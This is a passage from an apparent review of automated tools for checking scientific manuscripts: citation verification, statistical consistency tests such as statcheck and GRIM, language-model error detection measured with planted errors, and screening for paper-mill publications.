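This formula works best when the claim concerns what the paper is famous for. If the groups relevant to the claim carry less than 30% of the weight, the score cannot reach either threshold, no matter how clearly they agree.

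A more serious problem is that the citing papers can share an error. Few of the papers that cite Porter and Jick's letter acknowledge its limits. If BibAgent could not read the letter, it would probably find wide agreement among these papers that opioids are rarely addictive, and accept the miscitation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce shared misconceptions.

When BibAgent can read the cited paper, it first selects the three most relevant paragraphs and uses a small model to estimate the probability that a passage implies the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. If neither probability exceeds 90%, BibAgent runs a large language model five times and takes the majority verdict. This procedure processed 45% to 79% less text than submitting the whole paper, depending on the model.

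With the full text of the cited source, BibAgent solved 80% to 100% of the test items, depending on the language model it used. Without access to the source, it solved 54% to 80% of an easier subset, while the same models with web search solved 2% to 36%.

However, the test was unusually favourable to BibAgent. A language model wrote all 6,350 items, and every one is a miscitation, so the test could not measure how often BibAgent would flag a sound citation. An item also counted as solved if any of three attempts was right, so a program with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 94%. The scoring was strict in one respect, since an attempt had to explain the error correctly as well as detect it.

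### Tracing a claim through the citation network

Another approach treats the literature as a network of papers linked by citations. Early programs looked for unusual links, such as a citation between two fields that rarely cite each other. But an unusual citation may be sound, and most miscitations probably link papers on the same subject.

*Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents LAGMiD, a program that traces a claim through the citation network, from the citing paper to the cited one and then to the works cited there. At each step, a language model checks whether the citing text faithfully represents its source. In principle, this could reveal that the cited paper took the claim from somewhere else, or that the claim changed as authors repeated it.

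Tracing every citation in this way would be slow, so the team trained a graph neural network to imitate the language model's reasoning. This type of model learns from the links as well as the text. During training, the language model handled only the citations the network was least certain about. The finished detector was about 10 times as fast as asking the language model directly about each citation and 100 times as fast as having it trace the sources.

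LAGMiD detected miscitations with an F1 score of 0.92 on RED, a collection of reference errors labelled by people. But the RED test set has only 50 citations, and the score corresponds to about two missed errors and two false flags. LAGMiD scored 0.82 and 0.83 on two larger test sets. By itself, the tracing raised the language model's F1 score only from 0.81 to 0.83 on RED and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the largest set.

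The graph network outputs a probability, which gives an author nothing specific to answer. *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that instead displays, for each citation, passages copied word for word from the cited source. The 35 people who tried it rated it highly for trust and usefulness. These ratings do not show that the checker's verdicts were right, but readers can check each verdict against the passages.

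### Why scores fall on full papers and real errors

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, point out that citation measures with similar names may use different denominators and give the evaluator different evidence. Scores also depend on the material tested, as RefVerifier's verdicts on four test sets show. The program received the relevant text in each case, so the results exclude search errors.

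| Test set | Source of the errors | Text | Correct if "partially supported" counts as supported | Correct if it counts as "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Claims that experts wrote and labelled | Abstracts | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | False claims that a language model wrote | Abstracts | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | Real citations in biomedical papers | Passages from full papers | 72% | 32% |
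| SciCiteVal | Deliberate distortions of real citations | Short excerpts | 66% | 39% |

Searching a full paper adds further errors. RefVerifier placed the right passage in its top three for 98% of SciFact claims, which are checked against abstracts, but for only 68% of Citation-Integrity claims, which are checked against full papers. A full paper may have hundreds of sentences, many on the same subject, while an abstract states the main findings in a few. With an earlier search method, RefVerifier placed the right passage in its top ten for 75% of Citation-Integrity claims, but in its top three for only 52%.

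Evidence can also be in a table or figure, which a sentence search would miss. Sarol and colleagues excluded these fairly common cases from Citation-Integrity, so the collection is easier than real manuscripts in this respect. On the other hand, some of RefVerifier's apparent misses may have been valid passages that the students had not marked, because different students often chose different sentences.

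Failed searches lead to wrong verdicts. On the same 100 Citation-Integrity claims, RefVerifier was right 72% to 73% of the time with the passages from the test set, but only 59% to 64% with passages it found itself. Abstracts are easier to search than full papers, but they leave out many of the details and qualifications that decide whether a claim is accurate. In the test of claim normalization, encoders averaged 0.444 with abstracts and 0.551 with the best automatically retrieved evidence from full papers.

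Artificial errors tend to be easier to detect because they are clear-cut and may show signs of how they were made. According to Mocan and colleagues, the false claims in SCitance contain obvious negations, which inflate the scores. SciCiteVal's errors are also artificial, but it proved difficult, which Mocan and colleagues attribute partly to its short excerpts and its lack of "not enough information" cases.

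Real miscitations are often subtle. Only 3% of the citations in Citation-Integrity contradicted their source, while another 8% made a relevant claim that the source did not fully substantiate. To detect the second kind of error, a program has to establish that no passage in the source supports the unsupported part of the claim.

In the paper that introduced Citation-Integrity, Sarol and colleagues miscite Jergas and Baethge as finding that 25.4% of medical articles contained an error. That figure was the error rate among citing claims, and the share of articles with at least one error would be much higher. A program that looked for similar wording would probably miss the mistake, because the number and topic match the source and only the unit is wrong.

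### Why experts disagree about partial support

Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of citations and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. The three experts in the claim normalization study reached about 0.75, and the medical audits that reported agreement averaged 0.73. The students who labelled Citation-Integrity reached only 0.31, even after practice. They were not specialists in the papers' topics, and some of their eight categories differ mainly in degree, such as oversimplifying a finding and failing to substantiate a claim.

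Most disagreement concerns claims that go slightly beyond their source. Baethge and Jergas note that auditors may agree better on major errors than on minor ones. If a trial of women over 75 found that walking reduced falls, one expert may accept it as support for a statement about "older people", while another objects that the trial included no men. They disagree about how much generalisation a reader will expect, not about what the trial contains. Their judgement may also depend on whether the sentence introduces a topic or justifies a treatment, and on how cautiously it is worded. RefVerifier relaxes its criteria for claims with phrases such as "may indicate".

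How a test counts "partially supported" verdicts can change a program's score more than a better language model would. On Citation-Integrity, RefVerifier's accuracy was 72% when "partially supported" counted as supported and 32% when it counted as "not enough information". This 40-point difference means the program answered "partially supported" for at least 40 of the 100 claims that the test set treats as supported. Some of these answers may have been more accurate than the test set's labels, but others were probably quibbles. Reviewers who tried the program complained that small differences in terminology triggered the verdict, and one would have marked about a third of the "partially supported" claims as supported.

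He et al. suggest that human experts first review the claims that a program labels as major errors, along with papers with several such flags. This would avoid many disputes over partial support, but a miscitation like that of Porter and Jick's letter could end up near the bottom of the list.

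## Checking claims against the manuscript's own data and reasoning

Some false claims conflict with other parts of the same manuscript, so a program can detect them without any other document. The simplest checks redo the authors' arithmetic. In newer checks, a language model reads the methods, equations, tables and conclusions and lists possible mistakes.

### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychology papers usually report it with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. A program can recalculate the p-value from these two numbers. The free program statcheck (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) extracts such results from an article and flags those where the reported p-value does not match the recalculated one.

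Suppose a trial compares the walking speed of two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". With 28 degrees of freedom, a t statistic of 2.20 gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.036. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so statcheck flags the result. Both p-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the paper's conclusion would stand. If the paper reported "t(28) = 2.00, p < .05", the recalculated p-value would be 0.055, which is a decision error because the result is no longer significant.

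Nuijten, one of statcheck's developers, compares the program to a spellchecker in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). Nuijten estimates that about half of psychology articles contain at least one inconsistent p-value, and that in one in eight articles the inconsistency may change a conclusion.

A flag does not show which number is wrong. In the first example, the authors may have mistyped the test statistic, since t(28) = 2.76 would give p = .01. Some flagged results are correct. If the authors ran three tests and multiplied each p-value by three to correct for this, they would report 0.109 instead of 0.036, and statcheck would flag the result. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program's manual, warns that statcheck also flags the correct p-value, which is close to 1, when the effect in a one-tailed test is opposite to the predicted direction.

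Researchers disagree about how well statcheck works. Nuijten reports an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, and *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* cites agreement with human coders of 0.76 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites Schmidt's reanalysis of the developers' evaluation, which put recall at only 52%. High accuracy and low recall are compatible because most reported p-values are consistent. If 60 of 1,000 p-values are inconsistent and statcheck catches 31 of them with no false flags, its recall is 52% and its accuracy is 97.1%.

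Böschen's main objection is that statcheck reads only results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It skips a result if a semicolon replaces the comma before the p-value, or if an effect size stands between the test statistic and the p-value. Its output omits skipped results, so a report without errors may mean only that statcheck could not read them. Böschen, who wrote a competing program, tested which formats statcheck misses, but not how common they are in journals. Böschen accepts that the restriction may matter little to journals that enforce APA style.

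### Testing whether a mean is possible

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which applies to whole-number data such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a whole number divided by the number of answers.

Suppose 20 people rate their confidence in walking in whole numbers, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The ratings would have to add up to 20 × 3.48 = 69.6, which is impossible because whole numbers can't add up to a fraction. The nearest possible means are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70. The mistake could also be in the sample size, because 21 ratings that add up to 73 do average 3.48.

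The test is strongest for small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch about 80% of means with randomly wrong decimals. With 50 answers it would catch half. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test catches nothing. Averaging several questions also weakens the test, since 20 people who answer five questions each give 100 answers.

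Neither test would catch the hypothetical abstract's claim that a walking programme prevented falls, although both groups fell about equally often. The counts in the results table are possible, and the abstract contains no number to recalculate. Software would have to interpret the claim and compare it with the table to detect the contradiction.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal TMLR for mistakes. The model first listed objective mistakes, such as an incorrect formula or a table that contradicted the text, but not matters of judgement such as novelty. A second pass removed apparent false positives and marked mistakes that might affect the results or their interpretation. The program reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one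 in 99.2% of papers. It cost less than $0.50 per paper.

These errors occurred naturally in published papers, so no list of correct answers existed. To estimate precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 flags from 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They considered 86 of the confirmed errors substantive. In a minor case, a paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. In another paper, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

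Damaged text caused many of the false flags, as it does in reference checking. In one case, text extraction dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, and the program flagged the resulting error. The program also flagged a paper for using Z for a quantity that most authors write with a different symbol, even though the paper defined Z.

The 83% figure comes from people who built the program and read its reasoning before judging each flag. They reviewed less than 3% of the roughly 11,650 flags, all from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag. This matters for the reported rise at NeurIPS from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the program read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not explain the increase. But the 60 papers they reviewed are too few to show whether the share of false flags changed over the years.

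### Planting errors to measure recall

To measure recall, researchers plant errors in papers and count how many the program finds, since reviewing its flags cannot reveal the mistakes it missed. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The program found 60% of them, and its recall ranged from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for errors in mathematics. If natural mistakes are equally hard to find, the published papers contain about 6.5 mistakes each (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60).

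*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from papers accepted by ICML, another AI conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one of a paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine it. The team then discarded any error that the same model could find when it read the altered paper. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 inserted passed this and the other filters. The final set has 713 errors, one per altered paper. People examined 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

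FLAWS tests whether a model can locate an error. Each model returned up to ten excerpts, ranked by importance, and succeeded if any of them matched the affected text. It did not have to explain the error, so it could get credit for quoting the right passage for the wrong reason. GPT-5 did best, but its first excerpt matched the affected text for only 9.0% of the errors. Its full list, typically nine excerpts, included a match for 39.1%.

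GPT-5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini had planted but only 31% of the errors it had planted itself. The difference is largely due to the filter, which had already removed the errors that GPT-5 could find in its own set. The filter probably also explains much of the gap between GPT-5's 39% in FLAWS and its 60% in Bianchi and colleagues' test.

Three tests used newer models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao et al., 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) used preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers.

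| Test | Planted errors | What the program had to do | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in five AI papers | Report the error | 60% (GPT-5) |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 in AI papers | Quote the affected text | 39% (GPT-5) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four kinds of error in 24 papers | Quote the passage and explain the error | 72% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in 15 astrophysics preprints | Identify the error | 71% (Skepthical) |
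| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in 15 machine-learning preprints | Identify the error | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| Litvak | 100 in ten psychology papers | Identify the error | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own errors and its own standard for counting one as found. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with subtler ones. The planted errors also varied in quality. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs and judged 33 valid, while Litvak only spot-checked the set.

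OpenAIReview goes through the text one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. This raised GPT-5.5's recall from 60% to 72%. The gain was mostly in detecting flawed claims, reasoning and experiments, which often requires comparing distant passages. Recall stayed below 50% for small changes to equations and numbers.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, with two sets of instructions. When they asked only for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, it found 61%, including 91% of the numerical errors. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers only when it had the detailed instructions.

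Different models also find different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83% of the errors, and in Litvak's, all the systems together found 93 of 100. But each added system produces more comments for someone to read. The eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, compared with 512 from the best system alone, though many of the 3,641 are presumably duplicates.

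### False flags and short calculations

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false flags, which Litvak did not, by running each system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. Language models helped judge which flags were false, after one of them had set aside tentative comments, so an editor who read every comment would probably find more to dismiss.

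Users of a public version of OpenAIReview often complained about false positives. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model sort the 283 comments that users had voted down, and it classified 109 as false positives and another 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these numbers do not measure the program's precision.

Current models make few mistakes when the material is short. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested them on medical physics calculations, half with a planted error, and scored flagging, locating and correcting the error separately. GPT-6 Astra did all three for each of 75 faulty worksheets and wrongly flagged one of 75 correct ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less reliable when it saw only the result of a calculation. It flagged 148 of 150 wrong results but corrected only 125, and it wrongly flagged 16 of 150 correct results. A manuscript is harder to check because the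 program first has to work out which of the many statements in it to check against each other.

Older models were weak at the kind of contradiction in the walking example. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two of them on 145 verified errors. The better one, Pixtral-Large, found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors. Neither model detected any of the cases in which the text reversed a trend.

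### Natural errors and the missing answer key

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that researchers make, so some teams look for papers with known natural errors. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, and found that OpenAI's o3 did best. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes often don't specify the error. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes 717 defects in 200 mathematical preprints. Most of the defects came to light when the authors corrected them in a later version. This set is closer to real practice, but it favours mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed.

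An answer key of this kind can also make correct flags look false. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a program that checks proofs in statistics papers using language models and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In one paper with a published correction, the answer key listed only the known error, but the program raised other issues with eight of the twelve results. The researchers examined each issue by hand and found that several were real gaps, such as a condition missing from three of the results, though none affected the paper's main result.

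Programs do find serious natural errors that other checks miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a program for refereeing mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed all eleven, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error that affected three places in a draft proof after twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found nothing wrong. A clean report from several strong models therefore does not prove that a manuscript is correct. We cannot tell from these cases how often OSVerify itself misses an error.

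Outside mathematics, deciding whether a criticism is right usually takes a specialist. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that journal reviewers and AI had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of these arose because a model lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated a minor issue.

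### Omissions and invented data

A program can compare only what the manuscript contains. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. Litvak had removed from one paper the details of preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without that information, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. The remaining text contained no contradiction, so a reviewer would have had to know what was missing to find the error.

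Invented data are harder still to detect, because they can be consistent with everything the manuscript claims. Suppose nobody ran the walking trial. If the author types made-up means and p-values into a table, some may be impossible, and GRIM or statcheck may catch them. But the author can also invent a spreadsheet with 200 participants and analyse it with ordinary statistical software. Every mean is then possible, every p-value matches its test statistic, and the abstract can describe the table accurately. The manuscript would pass all the checks in this section, even though they would flag a single mistyped number in an honest paper.

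Detecting such data requires evidence other than consistency, as does screening for mass-produced papers. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) tries to detect AI-fabricated tables by measuring how probable their contents are according to a language model. One version, trained on output from GPT-4o, caught 72% of that model's fabrications and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the genuine examples. It caught 45% of fabrications from the newer GPT-5.2. Because the method looks for traces of a language model, it may also miss numbers made up by a person or produced by an ordinary random number generator.

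## Screening for paper-mill manuscripts

Because a paper mill's invented data can be internally consistent, screening programs compare manuscripts with each other instead of checking each one alone. They look for traces of mass production, such as wording, images or references that recur in papers by supposedly unrelated authors.

### How a paper mill works

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how paper mills keep down the cost of the manuscripts they sell. The mills probably start from ready-made sentences and change only the specialist terms, such as the gene or cancer type. They reuse or alter images and often cite their own earlier products. They may also send one manuscript to several journals at once.

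Other businesses act as brokers between authors and journals. Richardson, Hong and colleagues traced one called ARDA in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025). ARDA guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In five of these journals, between 34.0% and 98.7% of the articles were outside the journal's stated subject, such as an article on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

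GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers in which the share of suspected paper-mill manuscripts ranged from 2% to 46% across journals. The publisher Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 articles from its former Hindawi division and closed 19 of the division's journals.

An editor who reads a single paper-mill manuscript may find nothing wrong with it. The methods are conventional, the result is modest, and nothing on the page shows that dozens of other papers contain the same sentences with a different gene. The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026) says detection is hard partly because the papers are scattered across journals and people usually examine them one at a time.

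### Tortured phrases

A tortured phrase is a sign of copying that is visible in a single sentence. It is an odd paraphrase of a standard term, such as "fake neural organization" for "artificial neural network" or "irregular timberlands" for "random forests". It appears when someone runs copied text through paraphrasing software to get past a plagiarism check. Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov introduced the term in *Tortured phrases* (2021).

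Their website, the Problematic Paper Screener, keeps a list of known tortured phrases and searches for them in Dimensions, a database that indexes the text of papers. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) explains that the search runs daily and that people then assess the papers it finds. The list held 276 phrases in 2022. By February 2025 it held 6,545, and searches for them had found 18,582 documents, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

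This kind of flag is easy to check because the editor can see the phrase. But the screener finds only phrases already on its list. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested ways to discover new ones. The best used a language model to spot words that were improbable in context. It had a recall of 87% and a precision of 61%, so about two in five of its suggestions were wrong.

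Those figures are for phrases, and the screener's precision for whole papers is harder to establish. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022) reports 2,088 suspected papers on the public list. Users had judged 744 of them problematic, and nobody had yet assessed the other 1,344. The 2021 paper called for detection methods with known rates of false positives and missed cases.

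A tortured phrase is strong evidence of disguised copying, but an individual rather than a paper mill may have done the copying. The phrase can also be a quotation. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it and a human assessor to clear it.

### Templates and public data

A mill can also produce papers from real data. NHANES, a long-running health survey in the United States, publishes its data online. A mill can write one paper on whether a substance in the blood is associated with a disease, then change the substance or the disease to produce another. 100 substances and 50 diseases allow 5,000 papers. Even if none of the associations were real, about 250 would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

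A paper-mill manuscript can pass a consistency check if its data are genuine and its arithmetic is right. To find these manuscripts, a program can replace the substances and diseases in each title with blanks and count how many titles become identical. It can also look for sudden increases in the number of papers that use the same data set.

Honest epidemiologists use the same survey and reporting conventions, so a shared template does not show that a mill wrote the paper. Knowledgespeak reports that one publisher has adopted a separate term, "fast-churn science", for studies that meet formal publication requirements but rely on rapid use of data.

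### A classifier trained on retracted cancer papers

Exact matching fails when a mill varies its template, but a classifier may still detect the resemblance between its papers. Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers. Retraction Watch, which keeps a database of retractions, had labelled all of them as paper-mill products.

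The team needed an equal number of genuine papers for comparison. They could not verify thousands of papers, so they chose groups in which mill products were unlikely:

- About a third came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway.
- About a third came from four prestigious journals: *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*.
- Another 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan.
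- The remaining 5%, or 101 papers, came from Chinese institutions and had appeared in the same four journals.

The classifier estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper and averages these probabilities to score the whole paper. For example, a paper whose three sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.7. The team set the threshold for flagging a paper to keep false positives rare.

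The classifier was tested on papers held back from training and on a separate collection of suspected mill papers compiled by specialists in image manipulation.

| Test set | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the Retraction Watch set | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Compiled by image specialists | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

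The classifier also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found misidentified cell lines or wrong DNA and RNA sequences. It had no access to those findings. Some of the errors may have been honest mistakes, so this percentage does not measure recall.

Scancar and colleagues then ran the classifier on 2,647,471 original cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and it exceeded 10% in 2022 even for papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. The classifier flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer but less than 2% of those on epidemiology. It flagged 36% of papers with a first author from China, 20% of those with a first author from Iran and 2% of those with a first author from the United States.

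The 9.87% is the share of papers whose wording resembles that of retracted mill papers. It is not the share that mills wrote. The published confidence interval, 9.83% to 9.90%, does not account for the classifier's mistakes. Scancar and colleagues estimate a precision of about 70% if mills wrote 10% of the papers. But with the error rates from the first test, the classifier would then have flagged about 12.6% of papers, more than it did. It is possible to work backwards from the share it flagged:

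true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The rates from the first test give a true share of 6.7% and a precision of 59%, while those from the second give 10.4% and 92%. Both calculations assume that the classifier wrongly flags ordinary papers no more often than it flagged the comparison papers. It probably flags them more often, because a routine gene study from a little-known hospital resembles a mill paper more than an article in *Cell* does. The precision could therefore be below 59%.

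A flagged paper may come from a mill or involve some other misconduct, but it may also be honest work that a mill later copied or that its author modeled on a published mill paper. BERT does not show which features of the text led to its classification. Three journals from a major publisher are piloting the classifier on submissions, but Scancar and colleagues collected no data from the pilot.

### Papermill Alarm

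Papermill Alarm, a commercial program developed by Adam Day of the London company Clear Skies, also compares a paper with earlier papers from paper mills. Day links the program to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Library Learning Space (2022) reports that the program analyses titles and abstracts and found text very similar to that of mill papers in 1% of the papers listed in PubMed.

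beSpacific's *How big is science's fake-paper problem?* quotes a later estimate from *Nature* that 1.5% to 2% of all papers published in 2022 closely resembled mill products, as did 3% of those in biology and medicine. These rates are much lower than the 9.87% for cancer papers. Mills may favour cancer research, but the programs also differ in how close a resemblance they require to flag a paper. Day describes setting this threshold as drawing a line between two overlapping groups of papers.

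Day has also reported that Papermill Alarm detected signals in 98.9% of the papers Hindawi retracted over 12 months, but gives no false positive rate with that figure. The retracted papers may also have been unusually easy to detect, since many came from the same journals and period.

### Duplicated images

Biomedical papers often contain photographs of cells or protein tests, and a mill can reuse one photograph for many supposed experiments. Samsonau lists three programs that look for duplicated or manipulated images: Proofig, Imagetwin and Snappshot. Such programs typically convert each image into a compact numerical description and search for close matches, including cropped or rotated copies. Samsonau's comparison gives no accuracy figures for these programs.

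An image that appears twice in one manuscript may be a mistake made while assembling a figure, but the same image in papers by different teams is harder to explain. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of such cases from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. They linked papers that shared an image and kept only clusters of at least 30 papers, which left 2,213 papers in 20 clusters, the largest with 622.

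The team then divided the clusters into smaller groups and asked whether each group's papers had appeared close together in time. They measured this with entropy, which is low when most of the papers fall in a few years:

entropy = −sum of (share × log₂ share)

The entropy of a group's publication years is 0 if all its papers appeared in one year and 2 if they were spread evenly over four years. Nearly all the groups were far more concentrated by year and by publisher than chance would explain. A mill would produce this pattern if it made papers in batches from a fixed bank of images and placed each batch with a cooperative journal. Commenters may also contribute to the pattern by searching the same journal for more cases after finding one. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

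### Reference lists

A paper mill's reference list can be suspicious even if every work in it exists. The references may have little to do with the subject, perhaps because a client paid for citations. The publisher Springer Nature has a program that checks for irrelevant references. Invented references can also point to a mill, as can similar bibliographies across several papers. If two papers have 40 references each and 30 in common, they cite 50 different works between them, so the overlap is 30/50, or 60%. Papers from one honest laboratory can also overlap heavily, so overlap is stronger evidence when the authors have no connection.

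Another program, the Feet of Clay Detector, flags papers that cite retracted work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tested how well such citations predict retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. The study recorded which of them cited a paper that a journal had retracted by the end of January 2024, then counted retractions up to October 2026.

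| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Retracted later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,277,289 | 0.035% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 0.51% |
| 3 or 4 | 6,175 | 0.83% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 0.76% |

The rate levels off in the last row because most papers with five or more such references are reviews, which journals almost never retract. Without reviews, the rate in that row rises to 2.3%. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of retraction. This suggests that the pattern does not arise only because some journals retract many papers at once and papers in one journal tend to cite each other.

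Citations to retracted work are a poor screen for paper-mill manuscripts. In one study, journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, and 84% of all the papers that journals retracted had cited none. The study probably understates the signal's precision, because it counts a mill paper as a false flag if no journal has retracted it yet.

### Links among authors and editors

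A paper-mill manuscript needs an editor to accept it, so Richardson and colleagues looked for editors who had accepted unusually many papers that later raised concerns. They used *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor of each article. The journal had retracted 702 of its 276,956 articles, or about 0.25%.

The test assumes that each article has the average chance of retraction for its year. Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles, each with a 0.25% chance. The expected number of retractions is 0.25, and the probability of five or more is about 6 in a million. With thousands of editors, some will have unusually many retractions by chance, so the team adjusted the threshold to keep the expected share of such editors among those flagged to 5%.

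They found 22 editors with unusually many retractions and 33 with unusually many articles that readers had criticised on PubPeer. They then added editors who had unusually often submitted their own work to flagged editors, which brought the total to 45, or 0.25% of the journal's editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it retracted. More than half had also written articles that the journal retracted. One group, active in four countries between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their submissions to each other.

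The test selects editors by their retractions, so some excess is inevitable, though hardly one this large. Retractions are also not independent of one another. The journal retracted more than half of the articles that the 2020–2023 group had accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. For that group, the test's result partly reflects the journal's own investigation. The test would be more useful as an early warning if it worked before the first retractions, and the PubPeer comments may make that possible. Very fast acceptance, which some people regard as a sign of a mill, was less informative. It identified 88 editors but only seven authors who regularly went to them.

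Other programs assess the authors. Argos, a website launched in 2024, gives a paper a higher risk score if its authors have had other papers retracted or if it cites much retracted work, according to Slashdot. An honest researcher could receive a high score because of a former co-author.

Networks can extend well beyond the cases that prompt an investigation. KnowledgeWorks Global's *The Year in Research Integrity* describes a network of about 35 authors and editors that a publisher uncovered in 2025. The investigation led to at least 122 retractions, and the publisher's team considered more than 4,000 other papers worth a closer look.

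### How fast the output is growing

Richardson and colleagues also combined experts' lists of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers in all and compared their growth with that of science as a whole. The annual rates in the table are calculated from the doubling times.

| Kind of paper | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All publications | 15.0 years | 5% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
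| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill products | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, the annual number of suspected mill products would grow sixteenfold in six years, and total output by about a third. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers the team found in OpenAlex, and the team projects that only about 25% will ever be retracted.

The lists contain only detected papers, and more people look for such papers now than ten years ago. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been common and that better detection may account for some of the growth. The cancer classifier gives a partial check because it applies one standard to every year. Its flags also rose exponentially until 2022 but fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, so a doubling time estimated from earlier years may no longer apply.

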